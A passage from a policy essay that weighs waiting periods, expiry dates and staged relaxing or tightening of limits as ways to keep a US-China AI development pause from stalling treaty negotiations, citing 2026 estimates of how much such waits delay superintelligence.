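| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
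| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used a model by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their estimates and his are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous.

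A period of 126 days is about an eighth of the precedents' median time from formal talks to signature. The United States and China took roughly that long in 2026 to agree on an incident channel, and they left its details unsettled. Adding 126 days to Jurkovic's 14 months would give negotiators about a year and a half. Of the seven precedents, only the Montreal Protocol went from formal talks to signature in less time than that, and its negotiators were building on an existing framework.

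It would be unfair to judge the waiting period only by whether it allows time for a treaty, because Amodei did not present it for that purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate for the danger and wants development to stop. Lifland welcomes the wait as practice but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement, since its lead over China is much shorter than that.

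According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei instead relies on other means of restraining China, such as tighter chip controls, and thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. That may be right for a delay of a few months. But if companies used up the lead on a national waiting period, less of it would remain for a pause during talks with China.

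A waiting period is also too mild to remove much of the pressure to agree, because models would keep improving and the public would keep seeing them improve. Like all the mild proposals, it would keep governments worried but would not give them nearly enough time to negotiate a treaty.

### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy for stalling is to let the pause expire unless both governments renew it. Neither could then treat it as a permanent substitute for a treaty, and they could review what the talks had achieved at each renewal.

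An expiry date puts pressure on governments to agree only if they believe the pause might end. If both are convinced that resuming would be disastrous, each knows the other will renew, and the date no longer puts pressure on them. If one is eager to resume, the date gives it an advantage, because it can simply let the pause lapse. An expiry date therefore works best when both sides would dislike resuming but could survive it. That might be true for the next few years of AI development, but not once either country could build superintelligence within months.

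Renewal of the pause could depend on progress as well as a date. The two governments might have to exchange registers of their chips within six months and hold trial inspections within a year. These steps would expose a government that was stalling and bring working verification closer even if the main treaty was late. Someone would have to judge whether each government had taken the steps in good faith, so the requirements should be things both governments can count, such as the number of sites visited.

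### Relaxing or tightening in stages

Governments could also loosen the pause gradually while talks continued, for example by raising the cap on training by a fixed amount every three months until they signed a treaty. In the worked example, suppose this raised the monthly cost of delay from 0.5 to 2 units after three months. Holding out for six months would then cost 7.5 units (1.5 for the first three months and 6 for the next three), more than the expected saving of 6, so the government would concede. A gradual return to racing is more believable than a sudden one because neither side would have to take the whole risk at once.

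The drawback is that it creates pressure by bringing back the danger. It would also favour whichever country had more idle chips ready for each increase.

The opposite approach is to start with light limits and tighten them until there is a treaty. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a national rule that could work this way, although its purpose is to allow more safety testing. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then wait before using the model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could end the wait early for a particular model needed to deal with a specific emergency.

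If the United States and China adopted matching rules that imposed a wait, and lengthened it every few months until they agreed on a treaty, delay in the negotiations would cost companies more money without becoming more dangerous. Companies would then have a reason to press their governments to finish the treaty, but an equally good reason to press them to abandon the rules. The country whose companies lost more would be under more pressure to concede.

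Negotiators could offset some of that imbalance with other incentives. The United States could give China a reason to finish by holding back some access to advanced chips until inspectors had started work, much as the main sanctions on Iran stayed in place throughout its interim deal. American leaders might want to finish because their companies would be losing income during the pause. Both governments would still have to value a treaty more than winning the race, and a schedule of renewals or limits cannot make them do so.
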